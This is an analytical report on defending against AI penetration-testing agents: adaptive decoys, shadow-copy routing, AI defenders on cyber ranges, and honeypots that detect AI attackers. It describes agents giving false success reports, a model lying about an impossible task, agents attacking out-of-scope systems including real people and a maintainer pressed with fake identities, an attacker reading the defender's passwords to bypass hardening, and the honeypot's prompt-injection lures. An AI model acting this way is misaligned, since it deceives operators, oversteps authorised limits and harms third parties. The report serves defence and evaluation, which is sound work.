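
Most of the traps described so far were in place before the attack began, and an agent that doubted one could check it and go back to the real target. Some newer defences react during the attack. AgentTrap and AgentSnare generate new false answers to hold the agent's attention, but the agent can still reach the real flaw. When the Gingerbread House detects signs of an attack, it sends the attacker's later requests to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the application where exploits work but do no harm.

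In their developers' own tests on web applications, AgentTrap stopped about one attack in six and AgentSnare stopped all of them. The Gingerbread House stopped most or all, depending on the attacker. It could still fail against an attacker who keeps changing address, a case its developers didn't test.

### Why fixed decoys lose an agent

A conventional attack script that targets a fake host may keep attacking it until the script runs out of steps. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* points out that an agent can reconsider after every result whether the host is worth more effort. A fixed decoy cannot present anything new when the agent reconsiders.

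In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 fixed lures based on Mantis and on the traps of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues. They placed all 13 in the path of PentestGPT, which attacked 15 web applications using four recent models and got three attempts at each. PentestGPT broke into the same 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application with the lures as without them.

The agent did not react to eight of the 13 lures and used one or two actions on each of the other five. Six of the lures had nothing to do with what the agent was investigating. Another five were too easy to disprove. One of these advertised an account with a weak password, so the agent checked the server's list of accounts, found no such account and moved on. The last two contained garbled text, which the agent cleaned up while continuing with an exploit that already worked.

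In 2025, ten such traps on each machine had kept PentestGPT from completing even the first stage of an attack. Better models probably explain much of the change. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues also moved the lures into places such as comments in web pages, whereas Mantis delivers its instructions only after an agent has broken into a decoy. They also had an interest in the result, because they were testing the fixed lures against their own system.

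### How the benchmark decides who broke in

The 15 applications come from *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which the Gingerbread House study also uses. The benchmark contains 40 rebuilt web applications with real flaws that were all published in May and June 2024 and rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The agent can succeed in eight ways, such as reading a secret file, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. A grader running beside the application checks for the damage, so an agent can't pass merely by claiming success. In the harder "zero-day" version, the agent gets no description of the flaw.

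The best agent in the original study exploited 13% of the flaws when given a description and five attempts at each. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on 34 of the tasks without a description.

That 90% came from the first version of the benchmark, which had a faulty grader. The grader sometimes counted a database attack as successful because the command appeared in a log, even if the database had never run it. On some WordPress tasks, it could also count the application's own start-up changes as an attack. These errors inflate scores with and without a defence, so they can't explain why a defence would bring the score down to zero.

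### What each design does with an attacker

| | AgentTrap | AgentSnare | Gingerbread House |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What enters the decoy | Requests to a fake address that ordinary users never visit | An agent that follows a planted hint to a fake server | Every request from a client confirmed as an attacker |
| What the defence decides | How much apparent progress to show next | Which file, password or record to invent next | Whether the client is normal, suspect or confirmed |
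| What the agent sees | Replies that suggest it is getting closer | A server that grows as it explores | What looks like the same application |
| The real flaw | Reachable | Reachable | Out of reach once the client is confirmed |

AgentTrap first sends a reply that hints at a weakness. If the agent refines its attack, a language model writes replies that make the weakness look more promising. Once the agent seems committed, AgentTrap replies that privileged access requires an API key, to get the agent to send the key to which its own model use is billed.

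In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested eight agents, each with two models, on one application that contained a real flaw and a fake address. They ran each pairing three times in each condition. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defence, 44 with a fixed false reply and 38 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. The agents disclosed a key in 9 of the 48 AgentTrap runs.

Five of the eight lost successes came from two agents, CAI and pentestagent, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two Claude models mostly recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, ran its tools in a sandbox that had no access to the key, so it couldn't have given the key away even if its model had been fooled. A different set of eight agents could therefore easily have produced a figure much higher or lower than 79.2%.

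AgentSnare puts hints in places that attackers routinely check, such as page comments and response headers, that lead to a fake maintenance server requiring no password. When an attacking agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents contents to suit what the agent seems to be looking for, perhaps the address of a database and an account for it. Ordinary code checks these contents against a record of everything the agent has already seen, then stores them. If the agent opens the file again or tries the account, the server's responses are consistent with what it saw before. The quick checks that exposed the fixed lures are much less useful against this server.

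None of the 60 combinations of model and application ended in a break-in with AgentSnare in place. When the same hints led to Cowrie, a standard honeypot with a prepared set of files and replies, 19 combinations ended in a break-in. With HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its replies, 13 did.

AgentSnare absorbed half of the agents' actions, but this probably doesn't explain the whole result, because each agent could take 200 actions and would still have had about 100 left for the real application. False evidence of success may have mattered more. The agents submitted 724 claims that they had completed the task, and 648 of them (89.5%) relied on evidence from the decoy. With Cowrie, they submitted only 294 claims.

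The zero is also mostly evidence about two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, which account for 24 of the 29 break-ins without a defence. GPT-5.4 accounts for only three. By the Wilson formula used earlier, zero out of those 29 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues then ran *Rouxii*, the agent that checks for honeypots, on GPT-5.4. The agent still spent 40% of its actions on the decoy and never broke in, although a smaller share of its claims relied on fake evidence (78%, compared with 97% for PentestGPT on the same model). A server invented during the attack lacks the published signs that had helped *Rouxii* identify standard honeypots. But *Rouxii* broke into only three of the 15 applications without a defence, so this is weak evidence that AgentSnare can withstand a suspicious attacker.

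### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare protects the application only while the agent prefers the decoy. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) moved the agent into a decoy instead of letting it choose. The idea predates AI attackers. In 2005, researchers proposed sending suspicious traffic to a monitored copy of a service, and a 2014 design moved anyone who tried to exploit a patched flaw into a decoy. Roh and colleagues had a language model plan the bait for each application and tested the result on AI agents.

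Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents plan the decoys before any attack. An "analyst" reads the application's source code, tries out a test copy and lists up to ten likely places to attack. It isn't told which flaw the attacker will be able to use. A "designer" uses the list to write fake pages, fake addresses, canaries and hints that lead to them. Automatic checks reject any fake page whose address already exists in the real application. Planning cost a little over $2 per application and took about 10 minutes.

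During the attack, a router directs requests by fixed rules, without a language model. Each client starts as normal. It becomes suspect if it sends something that looks like an attack, or if five of its last 20 requests are for pages that don't exist. It becomes confirmed if it uses a canary, opens a fake page or address, or attacks one of the places on the analyst's list. Normal and suspect clients reach the real application. The confirming request and everything after it go to the shadow copy, and a client can never move back.

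In a hypothetical online shop, the search page is harmless, but the report page has a serious flaw that the analyst missed. The designer has planted a fake debug page.

| Attacker's request | State | What answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the home page | Normal | Real application |
| Tries a database attack on the search page | Suspect | Real application, where it fails |
| Opens the fake debug page | Confirmed | Shadow copy, with a fake key |
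| Sends a working exploit to the report page | Confirmed | Shadow copy, where it succeeds |
| Reads the secret file | Confirmed | Shadow copy, with a fake secret |

The attacker has found a real flaw and written a working exploit for it, but has stolen nothing. If it had tried the report page before the debug page, the exploit would have hit the real application.

This plan is fixed, like the 13 lures that failed in the *AgentSnare* test, but those lures had to hold the agent's attention throughout the attack, while the router works as soon as the agent touches one fake page. Even if the agent immediately recognises the page as a trap, the router has already sent it to the copy.

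### Where the exploits landed

Roh and colleagues tested the plan on Claude Opus 4.8 and on ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 20 further tasks that were not used in the design. The attackers had no description of the flaws.

| Attacker and tasks | Real break-ins, no defence | Real break-ins, with the plan | Exploit worked only on the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
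| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26/40 | 5/40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20/40 | 0/40 (31 valid runs) | 14/40 |
| ARTEX, further tasks | 15/20 | 0/20 | 12/20 |

Nine of the ARTEX runs on CVE-Bench with the plan are missing. One application never started, the defence could not be set up on another, and ARTEX broke the rules in seven runs by using a web tool. None of those seven ended in a break-in, so the count of break-ins would still be zero with them included.

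A second version of the defence added stricter rules for confirming attackers and a language model that planted more bait on the copy during the attack. It reduced Opus 4.8's break-ins from five to one and kept ARTEX's at zero, but it wasn't significantly better than the fixed plan on any measure. Across both versions, the defence diverted ARTEX to the copy but didn't stop it from finding and using a flaw there in 61 of 120 tasks.

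The test was too small to show whether the defence also made exploits harder to develop. On the further tasks, ARTEX succeeded 15 times without a defence and 12 times on the copy with the fixed plan, a difference that could easily be chance. ARTEX also had 25% more time when the defence was on, partly to make up for the delays of two to four seconds that the defence added to its false answers.

The study also doesn't show that moving an attacker to a copy is better than blocking it, because Roh and colleagues didn't include a blocking defence for comparison. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the fixed plan, the confirming signal was an attack on one of the places the analyst had listed, with no bait involved. A firewall that rejected those requests might have prevented just as many break-ins. The copy has two plausible advantages over blocking. It doesn't prompt the attacker to try another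 way in, and a successful exploit on it shows the defender which flaw to fix.

### Agents that report a false success

In its reports to its operator, ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with either version of the defence. In 20 of those 30, it had no working exploit, so the bait alone produced the false finding. The count of 30 is approximate because Roh and colleagues looked at only one secret per run and relied on a single, AI-assisted reading of the reports.

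In seven other runs, ARTEX recorded a planted secret but came to doubt it by testing whether the answers made sense. One fake page reported a successful connection to a network port that was closed, so ARTEX concluded that the page couldn't be trusted.

Suspicion of one item didn't always carry over to the next. Five of the 30 reports called something else a decoy. In one, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password, decided it was a decoy because the login failed, and then reported a secret key from the same file as real without checking it. ARTEX had noticed a problem with the password but didn't recognize it as a good reason to doubt the key too.

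Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both attackers were told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but Opus 4.8 was also given debug pages, backup files and leaked credentials as examples and asked to note any decoys. Its better record may be due as much to those instructions as to the model.

Agents also claim false successes when nobody is deceiving them. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 describes a test by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. ARTEX, unlike GPT-5.5, had been given false evidence. But the Gingerbread House study didn't count ARTEX's false findings without a defence, so we can't compare the 30 it reported with the number it would have reported anyway.

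A false report helps the defender most if the operator believes it and moves on. Operators who automatically test every stolen key, as some ARTEX users do, would soon discover the fake, and might then attack again.

### What gets through before confirmation

With the fixed plan, the router typically confirmed ARTEX on its fifth or sixth request, within half a minute. The slowest case took 31,421 requests. ARTEX flooded an upload address that didn't exist, which made it a suspect but didn't confirm it, and 133 seconds passed before it opened a fake page. The flood did no damage only because the address was wrong. The stricter version of the defence, which confirms a suspect client at its 20th request, caught ARTEX after 17 requests on the same task.

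The analyst listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. ARTEX could exploit six of the applications where the analyst missed it when they were undefended, but with the defence in place, the router caught ARTEX doing something else first each time. A more selective attacker might go straight to the flaw. This could be how Opus 4.8 broke in five times, even though Roh and colleagues had designed the defence using observations of Opus 4.8 on these same tasks. They can't check this explanation because they don't have the router's records for those runs.

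The zeros for ARTEX are also less certain than they look. It could break into 30 of the applications without a defence and had a valid run against the fixed plan on each. If its true chance of breaking in were p, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 2.5%, as an exact 95% interval does, gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/30) ≈ 11.6%.

So the results can't rule out that ARTEX would get through about one time in nine. Its success rate clearly did fall. On each set of tasks, ARTEX successfully attacked 15 applications without a defence but failed against them with one, and the reverse never happened. But each application faced only one scored attack per version of the defence, whereas a real attacker can try again. ARTEX also kept notes between tasks, which could have helped or misled it. The fall remained significant when Roh and colleagues excluded tasks where ARTEX had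 seen notes from an earlier attack on the same flaw.

### Attackers who change address and customers who get trapped

All of the attacker's traffic reached the router through its own separate entrance, so the router never had to identify which requests came from the same client. On a real website, it would need something like an internet address or a login session to do that, and an attacker who changed it would be treated as a new, normal client. The attacker that failed to breach Perplexity had about 290 proxy addresses. If each address could send five requests before the router confirmed it as an attacker's, the attacker could make about 1,450 requests to the real application.

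The copy might even help such an attacker, because an exploit developed on a clone should also work on the real application. An operator could then send the exploit as the first request from a new address. The router would divert that request only if the analyst had listed the vulnerable page, and the analyst missed that page in 17 of 39 plans. In those cases, the exploit would reach the real application. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that changing identity could weaken the defence, but they didn't test it. A defender could reduce the danger by patching any flaw that an attacker exploits on the copy, provided the patch is ready before the attacker returns.

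The router could also flag customers by mistake. To test for this, Roh and colleagues ran a program that followed ordinary links after each attack. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed the program as an attacker, and marked it suspect twice because one application had broken links. The test was gentle, since the program never logged in, searched or uploaded anything. The router would send a customer's coding agent straight to the copy if the agent opened a fake page while exploring, as the legitimate agent did in *Optional Traps*.

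The gateway in *Optional Traps* suspended a client for 15 minutes, and the client could tell that something was wrong. A customer on a shadow copy might place an order that appears to succeed but never arrives. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release people from the copy, but someone would first have to notice that those people were there.

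## Patched services, endpoint detection and active defenders

Most defences don't try to deceive the attacker. When an attacking agent meets a patched service, endpoint detection or an active defender, it loses something it expected to have, usually without any explanation.

Few public tests show how well AI attackers cope with these defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest one, in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks guarded by an AI defender running on the same model. The defender kept the attacker out of one network completely but lost the other. Each result comes from a single run, and the defender was probably less responsible for its win than the result suggests.

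### What a blocked agent sees

When a patch blocks an exploit, the service keeps responding, as it would if the attacker had made a typing mistake. A good attacker checks once that it ran the exploit correctly, then looks for a different weakness. In one test, Opus 4.6 tried exploits for two known operating system flaws. Both failed because of patches, and it then got administrator rights with a default password. An agent that adapts badly keeps running the same exploit with small changes, or decides after one failure that the whole network is secure.

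When endpoint detection blocks a program, the program may stop partway through or its file may disappear. An agent that mistakes this for an ordinary crash will run the program again and probably set off another alert. The agent would do better to assume that a defender may now know about the intrusion. Whether it should then stop or look for a route that doesn't need the program depends on how much its operator minds getting caught.

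When a password stops working on a machine that accepted it an hour earlier, a defender might have revoked it, but it might also have expired, or too many wrong guesses might have locked the account. If several accounts fail together, a defender has probably changed all their passwords. Trying the old passwords on other machines then only produces more failed logins for the defender to notice, so the agent needs a new source of access.

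When a defender isolates a machine, every connection to it times out, but the same thing happens when the agent's own connection drops, which is common. On one commercial practice network, lost connections and frozen tools cut short 8 of 10 runs by the older Claude Opus 4.5. An agent can tell the two apart by contacting another machine it could reach before. If that machine responds, the agent should continue from there or stop, instead of scanning the unresponsive one for hours.

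An agent can repeat work because it has lost its record of that work, not because it misunderstood a failure. In runs longer than about eight hours, the harness used by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues shortened the agent's history to fit the model's memory. This deleted passwords and scan results, so the agent scanned the same machines again and retried attacks it had already finished. Saving notes to a file for each machine reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

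An agent may also hide a failure by claiming success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple test in which a model needs a search tool that isn't available. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that the tool was missing. An attacking agent with the same habit might list a revoked password as working, and its operator would find out only by trying it.

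### Defending one machine or all of them

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has several authors from Alias Robotics, which develops the harness used in the study, and others from CYBER RANGES, which sells training exercises. Both companies benefit if ranges with AI defenders become popular.

The first tests used two small networks on an open-source platform, where the attacker, Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect flags. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers.

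| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine achieved little because the attacker found another like it. On the smaller network, the defender secured the main web server within five minutes, but the attacker broke into a second web server with the same flaw and took four flags. Against the Opus defender, it took 53 minutes to reach its first flag instead of 29. Sperisen and colleagues had warned that agents may exploit systems that a company has only partly patched, as happened here.

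On the larger network, a single defender saved at most two of the 20 flags that the attacker could reach. The paper reports this as a 40% success rate for the defence because it also counts the ten flags that the attacker never reached even without a defender. By that measure, the success rate with no defender is 33%.

The zeros on the larger network are weak evidence of a good defence, because the defenders set the firewall on every machine to refuse all traffic. This made every server unreachable to legitimate users as well as attackers, and the test didn't measure whether staff or customers could still use the network. A company that responded this way to every suspected intrusion would seriously disrupt its own business.

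*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much defensive actions disrupt legitimate work. The test network had 37 machines, simulated staff and an automated attacker that did not use a language model. Defenders could shut a machine down or disconnect it from the network, and each action carried a penalty. A simple program that acted on every alert blocked the attack but disrupted a lot of legitimate work. Agents trained by trial and error did better overall, and one consistently beat the simple program. Five human operators had the lowest total penalty because they handled false alarms better.

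### Two larger networks

The two larger networks came from CYBER RANGES' professional exercises. The attacker started with the addresses of the outermost machines. The defender had a map of the whole network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start.

| Network | Defender | Length of run | Machines taken | Attacker detected | Attacker contained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
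| Technology company | None, first attempt | 5 h 04 min | 6 of 13 | – | – |
| Technology company | None, second attempt | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 | – | – |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 | About 2 h | Never |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 | About 20 min | Never |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 | – | – |
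| Healthcare provider and government agency | None, all sessions | About 48 h | 16 | – | – |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 | 32 min | 48 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 | Never | Never |

The total of 16 includes a machine outside the 15 originally counted, left over from the earlier intrusion that the exercise simulates.

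Against the undefended technology company, the attacker used only default, reused or exposed passwords, so patching software would not have stopped it. The Opus defender responded sensibly by changing every password on the company's Windows network. It also blocked the attacker's address after detecting 6,192 password guesses.

The defender left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in and found the defender's commands in its records, including one that contained the new password for an administrator account. The attacker used that password to copy the login data of every user on the Windows network, about four and a half hours into the exercise.

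The attacker adapted well. After losing its access, it looked for a new source of passwords and found one that the defender had created by accident. A canary in the monitoring records, such as a fake administrator password, would probably have caught the attacker, because it used the monitoring tools for its own purposes in three of the four experiments that the researchers compared.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the defender tripled the time the attack took and cut the number of machines lost by 45%. The evidence for the 45% reduction is weak, because the attacker also took only six machines in its first undefended attempt, when several workstations crashed. The evidence for a delay is better. Against the weaker defender, the attacker copied the same login data after 1 hour 44 minutes.

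That weaker defender, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker much sooner than Opus had and removed malware that Opus had missed. But it changed no passwords, and most of its 66 helper agents worked on tasks unrelated to the attack. In the fourth hour, it turned off password logins on its own machine without setting up another way in, which locked it out for the rest of the exercise. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as it had with nobody defending. Early detection made no difference because the defender didn't use the time to close the attacker's route. The researchers had written the defender's instructions for Opus, so alias2-mini might have done better with instructions written for it.

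The Opus defender won on the second network. Before the attack began, it removed existing malware and added 17 firewall rules. The attacker's scans then produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, despite instructions to work slowly and quietly. The defender noticed and within 16 minutes had blocked the attacker's address on both outer firewalls and three mail servers.

The attacker's instructions also told it to stop and reassess at any sign of detection. Instead, it spent the next six hours trying to get past the block. One attempt partly worked and reached some login prompts, but the attacker had no valid password. It eventually went idle, and the researchers ended the run. It had changed its plan several times without making progress, so counting new attempts would have made it look more adaptable than it was.

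The attacker took 16 machines in the undefended network over about 48 hours and several sessions, whereas the defended run, in which it took none, lasted less than seven hours. The first undefended session lasted just over four hours and ended with three machines, all of them firewalls. A fairer comparison is therefore between roughly three machines and none.

In the alias2-mini run, the defender never detected the attack, put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. The attacker still took nothing, mostly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Those protections may also explain much of the Opus defender's success.

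They also gave the Opus defender time to respond. In Tracebit's cloud tests, a typical attack reached its first critical action after roughly ten minutes. A defender that took 32 minutes to notice such an attack and another 16 to block it would have been far too late.

The paper's headline range for attacker success with a defender, 0–55%, omits the defence's worst results. The 55% comes from the technology company, where the attacker took six machines with a defender present and 11 without one. The same calculation gives 100% against alias2-mini. The researchers do acknowledge that results vary between runs, and that their noisy attacker probably made detection look easier than it would be against a stealthier one.

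### Endpoint detection

There are few public measurements of how AI agents fare against endpoint detection. *BypassGym* (November 2026) tested five models against six commercial products. It began with three unmodified test programs, which all succeeded on an unprotected machine but succeeded in only 3 of 18 checks against the products.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* is one of the few accounts of agents working in a real environment with its normal monitoring. In a two-week exercise in 2026, AISI staff let several models attack a test copy of the institute's research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and looked for ways to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150.

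A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, with a sensor on each machine, detected repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials and some unexpected traffic. AISI did not publish alert counts or say how long into an attack the alerts arrived, so the results don't show whether a defender could have stopped the agents in time.

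The models also overstated some of their findings. They reported the most "high" and "critical" flaws when they only read the source code. An experienced engineer found that many of these flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit, sometimes because another part of the system already dealt with the problem.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long attack, adapting its plan and recovering when a step fails. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two scored almost the same on evasion. A newer model may therefore be much better at replacing a failed exploit but about as easy to detect as an older one.

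After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI said it would simulate defended environments with endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, still has nobody responding to alerts. Testing a current model against both endpoint detection and a responder, with enough runs to estimate a success rate, would be much more informative than anything published so far.

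### Whether models do poorly on defended networks

In the sponsored interview with Big Technology, Horizon3's Snehal Antani also said AI models are "not good at all in networks that are actively fighting back". He said they are fundamentally unable to operate where the environment changes. Horizon3 benefits if companies believe laboratory scores are misleading.

Some evidence supports him. Opus 4.6 took nothing from the second CYBER RANGES network and triggered thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy. Many current attackers use cheaper models that may well do worse.

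But when a defender at the technology company changed every password on the Windows network during an attack by Opus 4.6, the model still found a new one and took control, so the claim of a "fundamental inability" is wrong. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models have completed Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra also got past Tracebit's full set of traps in most runs. Nobody was responding to alerts in the Zero Energy or Tracebit tests.

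The test of Opus 4.6 better supports the narrower claim that agents are easy to notice but hard to stop unless the defender also closes the routes they use. At the technology company, the Opus defender closed most of those routes but lost because it missed one.

None of these studies compares the agents with human attackers on the same defended network. Skilled human attackers also lose access when a defender changes a password or isolates a machine, so an agent's low score doesn't necessarily mean it adapts worse than they do.

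### When a blocked agent attacks something else

When blocked, some agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* widened their attack to the infrastructure running the range. Any test with strong defences must therefore measure whether agents stay within scope, the set of systems they may attack.

An agent can score well by avoiding the defence altogether. In an early experiment, the attacker and defender shared a computer. The attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, and used the passwords to bypass all of the defender's hardening. The researchers then moved the two to separate machines.

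Suppose a defence cuts an agent's successes from 8 in 10 runs to 2, but the agent wins another 3 runs by breaking into the computer that hosts the range. A test that counts only flags will report 5 successes and make the defence look much weaker than it is. It will also rank this agent above one that stayed within scope and failed.

The other reason is that the attack may reach people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two ranges in July 2026, with internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

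In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

A setup error had led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards this behaviour. That is a particular concern for defended ranges, because a good defence makes a task harder and sometimes impossible. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, AISI had meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks but hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet.

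Clear instructions greatly reduce out-of-scope attacks. AISI later put GPT-6 Astra in simulations of difficult security tasks with apparent internet access, and OpenAI published the results. Astra attacked systems outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

In a sample of runs chosen because they were likely to produce out-of-scope attacks, Astra's reasoning addressed scope every time, and it often attacked anyway. Its reasoning also frequently raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it took the environment to be simulated, the 12% figure would overstate the danger outside a test.

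A model that respects one boundary may still cross another. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier flag in the surrounding test system, which was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, but it left its scope in 12% of AISI's simulations.

Developers are also training models to respect barriers, which complicates tests of adaptability. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round a restriction, such as an access-denied error, in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Stopping is the right response for an office assistant, but in an authorised attack exercise it would look like giving up. Evaluators testing adaptability therefore have to tell the model which barriers it may try to get past, and check afterwards that it left the others alone.

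## Catching AI attackers on the open internet

Researchers launched most of the agents described above, so they knew an AI was attacking. Someone who runs a honeypot on the open internet has to use the commands it receives to work out whether an attacker is an AI, and nearly all of those commands come from ordinary scripts.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) was the first published attempt to catch AI attackers on the open internet. It reported 8 potential AI agents among 8,130,731 hacking attempts, few enough that errors could explain all of them. Honeypots in 2026 recorded much clearer cases, including an attacker that sent its agent's full instructions to a fake AI service. These cases leave little doubt that attackers use AI agents, but they don't show how often.

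### Scripts, people and agents

A honeypot operator can look for four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Script | Person | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer to a planted question | None | Correct, after several seconds | Often correct, sometimes within two seconds |
| Gap between commands | Usually very short | Several seconds or more | From about a second to tens of seconds |
| Reaction to an unexpected error | Repeats the command or moves on | Corrects it, often in minutes | Corrects it, often in seconds |
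| Captured instructions | None | None | The operator's prompt, if it leaks |

The first two kinds work best together. A script can't answer a question such as "What sound do cats make?", the example in Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer*. A person can, but not as quickly as an LLM, so a quick and correct answer suggests that the attacker is an AI.

Adaptation is harder to judge, because people adapt too and a good script has fallback steps for common errors. Captured instructions are the strongest evidence, since an ordinary script has no reason to send a long text telling a model how to attack, but honeypots rarely receive such instructions.

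### Palisade's eight detections

Reworr and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks. They modified the Cowrie honeypot, which imitates a server with remote login, and ran it on 10 internet addresses in several countries. To attract visitors, they listed it on search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines and gave it names that suggested government defence work.

The researchers planted text in the login message, in the output of common commands and in files. In one message, they posed as the agent's own user and asked it to run a made-up command. In another, they said the command needed a key, the name of the first US president. If a visitor entered "Washington", they then asked it for a poem about its original purpose, which might reveal its operator's instructions.

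The researchers first tested their own agents, which ran on GPT-4o. These agents were more willing to perform an extra action than to reveal their instructions, so the honeypot asked for the action first. A message disguised as an important note from the user also worked better than telling the agent to ignore its instructions.

The 8 detections occurred over about three months, and the paper describes two of them. One visitor responded to the planted text with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but didn't reveal its instructions. The other also responded, but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person who did what the text asked.

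The latest figures available on the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* are from December 2025. By then the honeypot had recorded 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 "confirmed" agents, which had also passed the timing check. Detections did not become more frequent during 2025, although AI agents became much better at hacking.

The dashboard counts attempts, so the 14 detections may have come from fewer than 14 agents. They came from seven internet addresses, three of which produced ten of the detections. Two of those three addresses are almost identical and may belong to the same visitor. The later detections are also slightly weaker evidence than the first eight, because the paper printed the made-up command and its key. Unless Palisade has changed them, anyone could write a script that gives the right answer.

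### Why one error in a million matters

Suppose the test wrongly flags one in a million attempts that don't come from an agent. With no agents at all, Palisade would have expected

8,130,731 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 8.1 detections,

which is what it got.

Even if some attempts do come from agents, most detections can still be wrong. Let π be the share of attempts that come from agents, s the chance that the test catches one, and f the chance that it flags anything else. The share of detections that are real is

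sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose one attempt in a million comes from an agent, the test catches half of the agents, and its false positive rate, f, is one in a million. Then 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or a third, of its detections are agents. The other two thirds are false positives, even though the test correctly classifies 99.9999% of ordinary traffic.

Showing that f is low enough takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that f is below one in a million, a researcher would need about three million attempts known not to have come from agents, with no false alarms among them. Traffic from the open internet isn't labelled by whether it came from an agent.

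Scripts probably cause false alarms in far fewer than one in a million attempts, because a script is very unlikely to enter "Washington" by accident after a made-up command. People are more likely to cause them. If one attempt in 1,000 came from a person, and one in 1,000 of those people answered the question out of curiosity, there would also be about eight detections. These rates are hypothetical but not absurd.

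The timing check should remove most of these people, and it left only 3 of the 14 detections. But it may have removed some agents too. The researchers based their threshold of 1.7 seconds on GPT-4o, and newer models often reason at length before they act. The suspected agent on AWS's fake server took about eight seconds per action, so the check would have classed it as a person.

A fixed speed threshold is therefore a poor test for current agents. A better test is whether the visitor was too fast for a person doing that task.

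### An attacker that fixed its own error

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a case from the security company Sysdig in which an attacker broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and went on to attack a database server elsewhere. The Langflow server was probably a honeypot, though Clark never calls it one, because it contained planted text and Sysdig captured the attacker's commands.

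On the second server, the attacker added an administrator account and tried to log in, but the login failed, probably because a missing program had left the stored password blank. Within 31 seconds, the attacker sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account, created the stored password by a different method and added the account again, and the next login worked.

A person could hardly have found the cause and written the code in 31 seconds. A script could have contained this fallback, but the attacker made other corrections too. When a storage service replied in a different format than requested, the attacker read the new format in its next command. When the database rejected a deletion because other data depended on it, the attacker switched off that check and tried again. These corrections are good evidence that a model was choosing the commands, because a fixed script is unlikely to contain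 the right correction for so many different errors.

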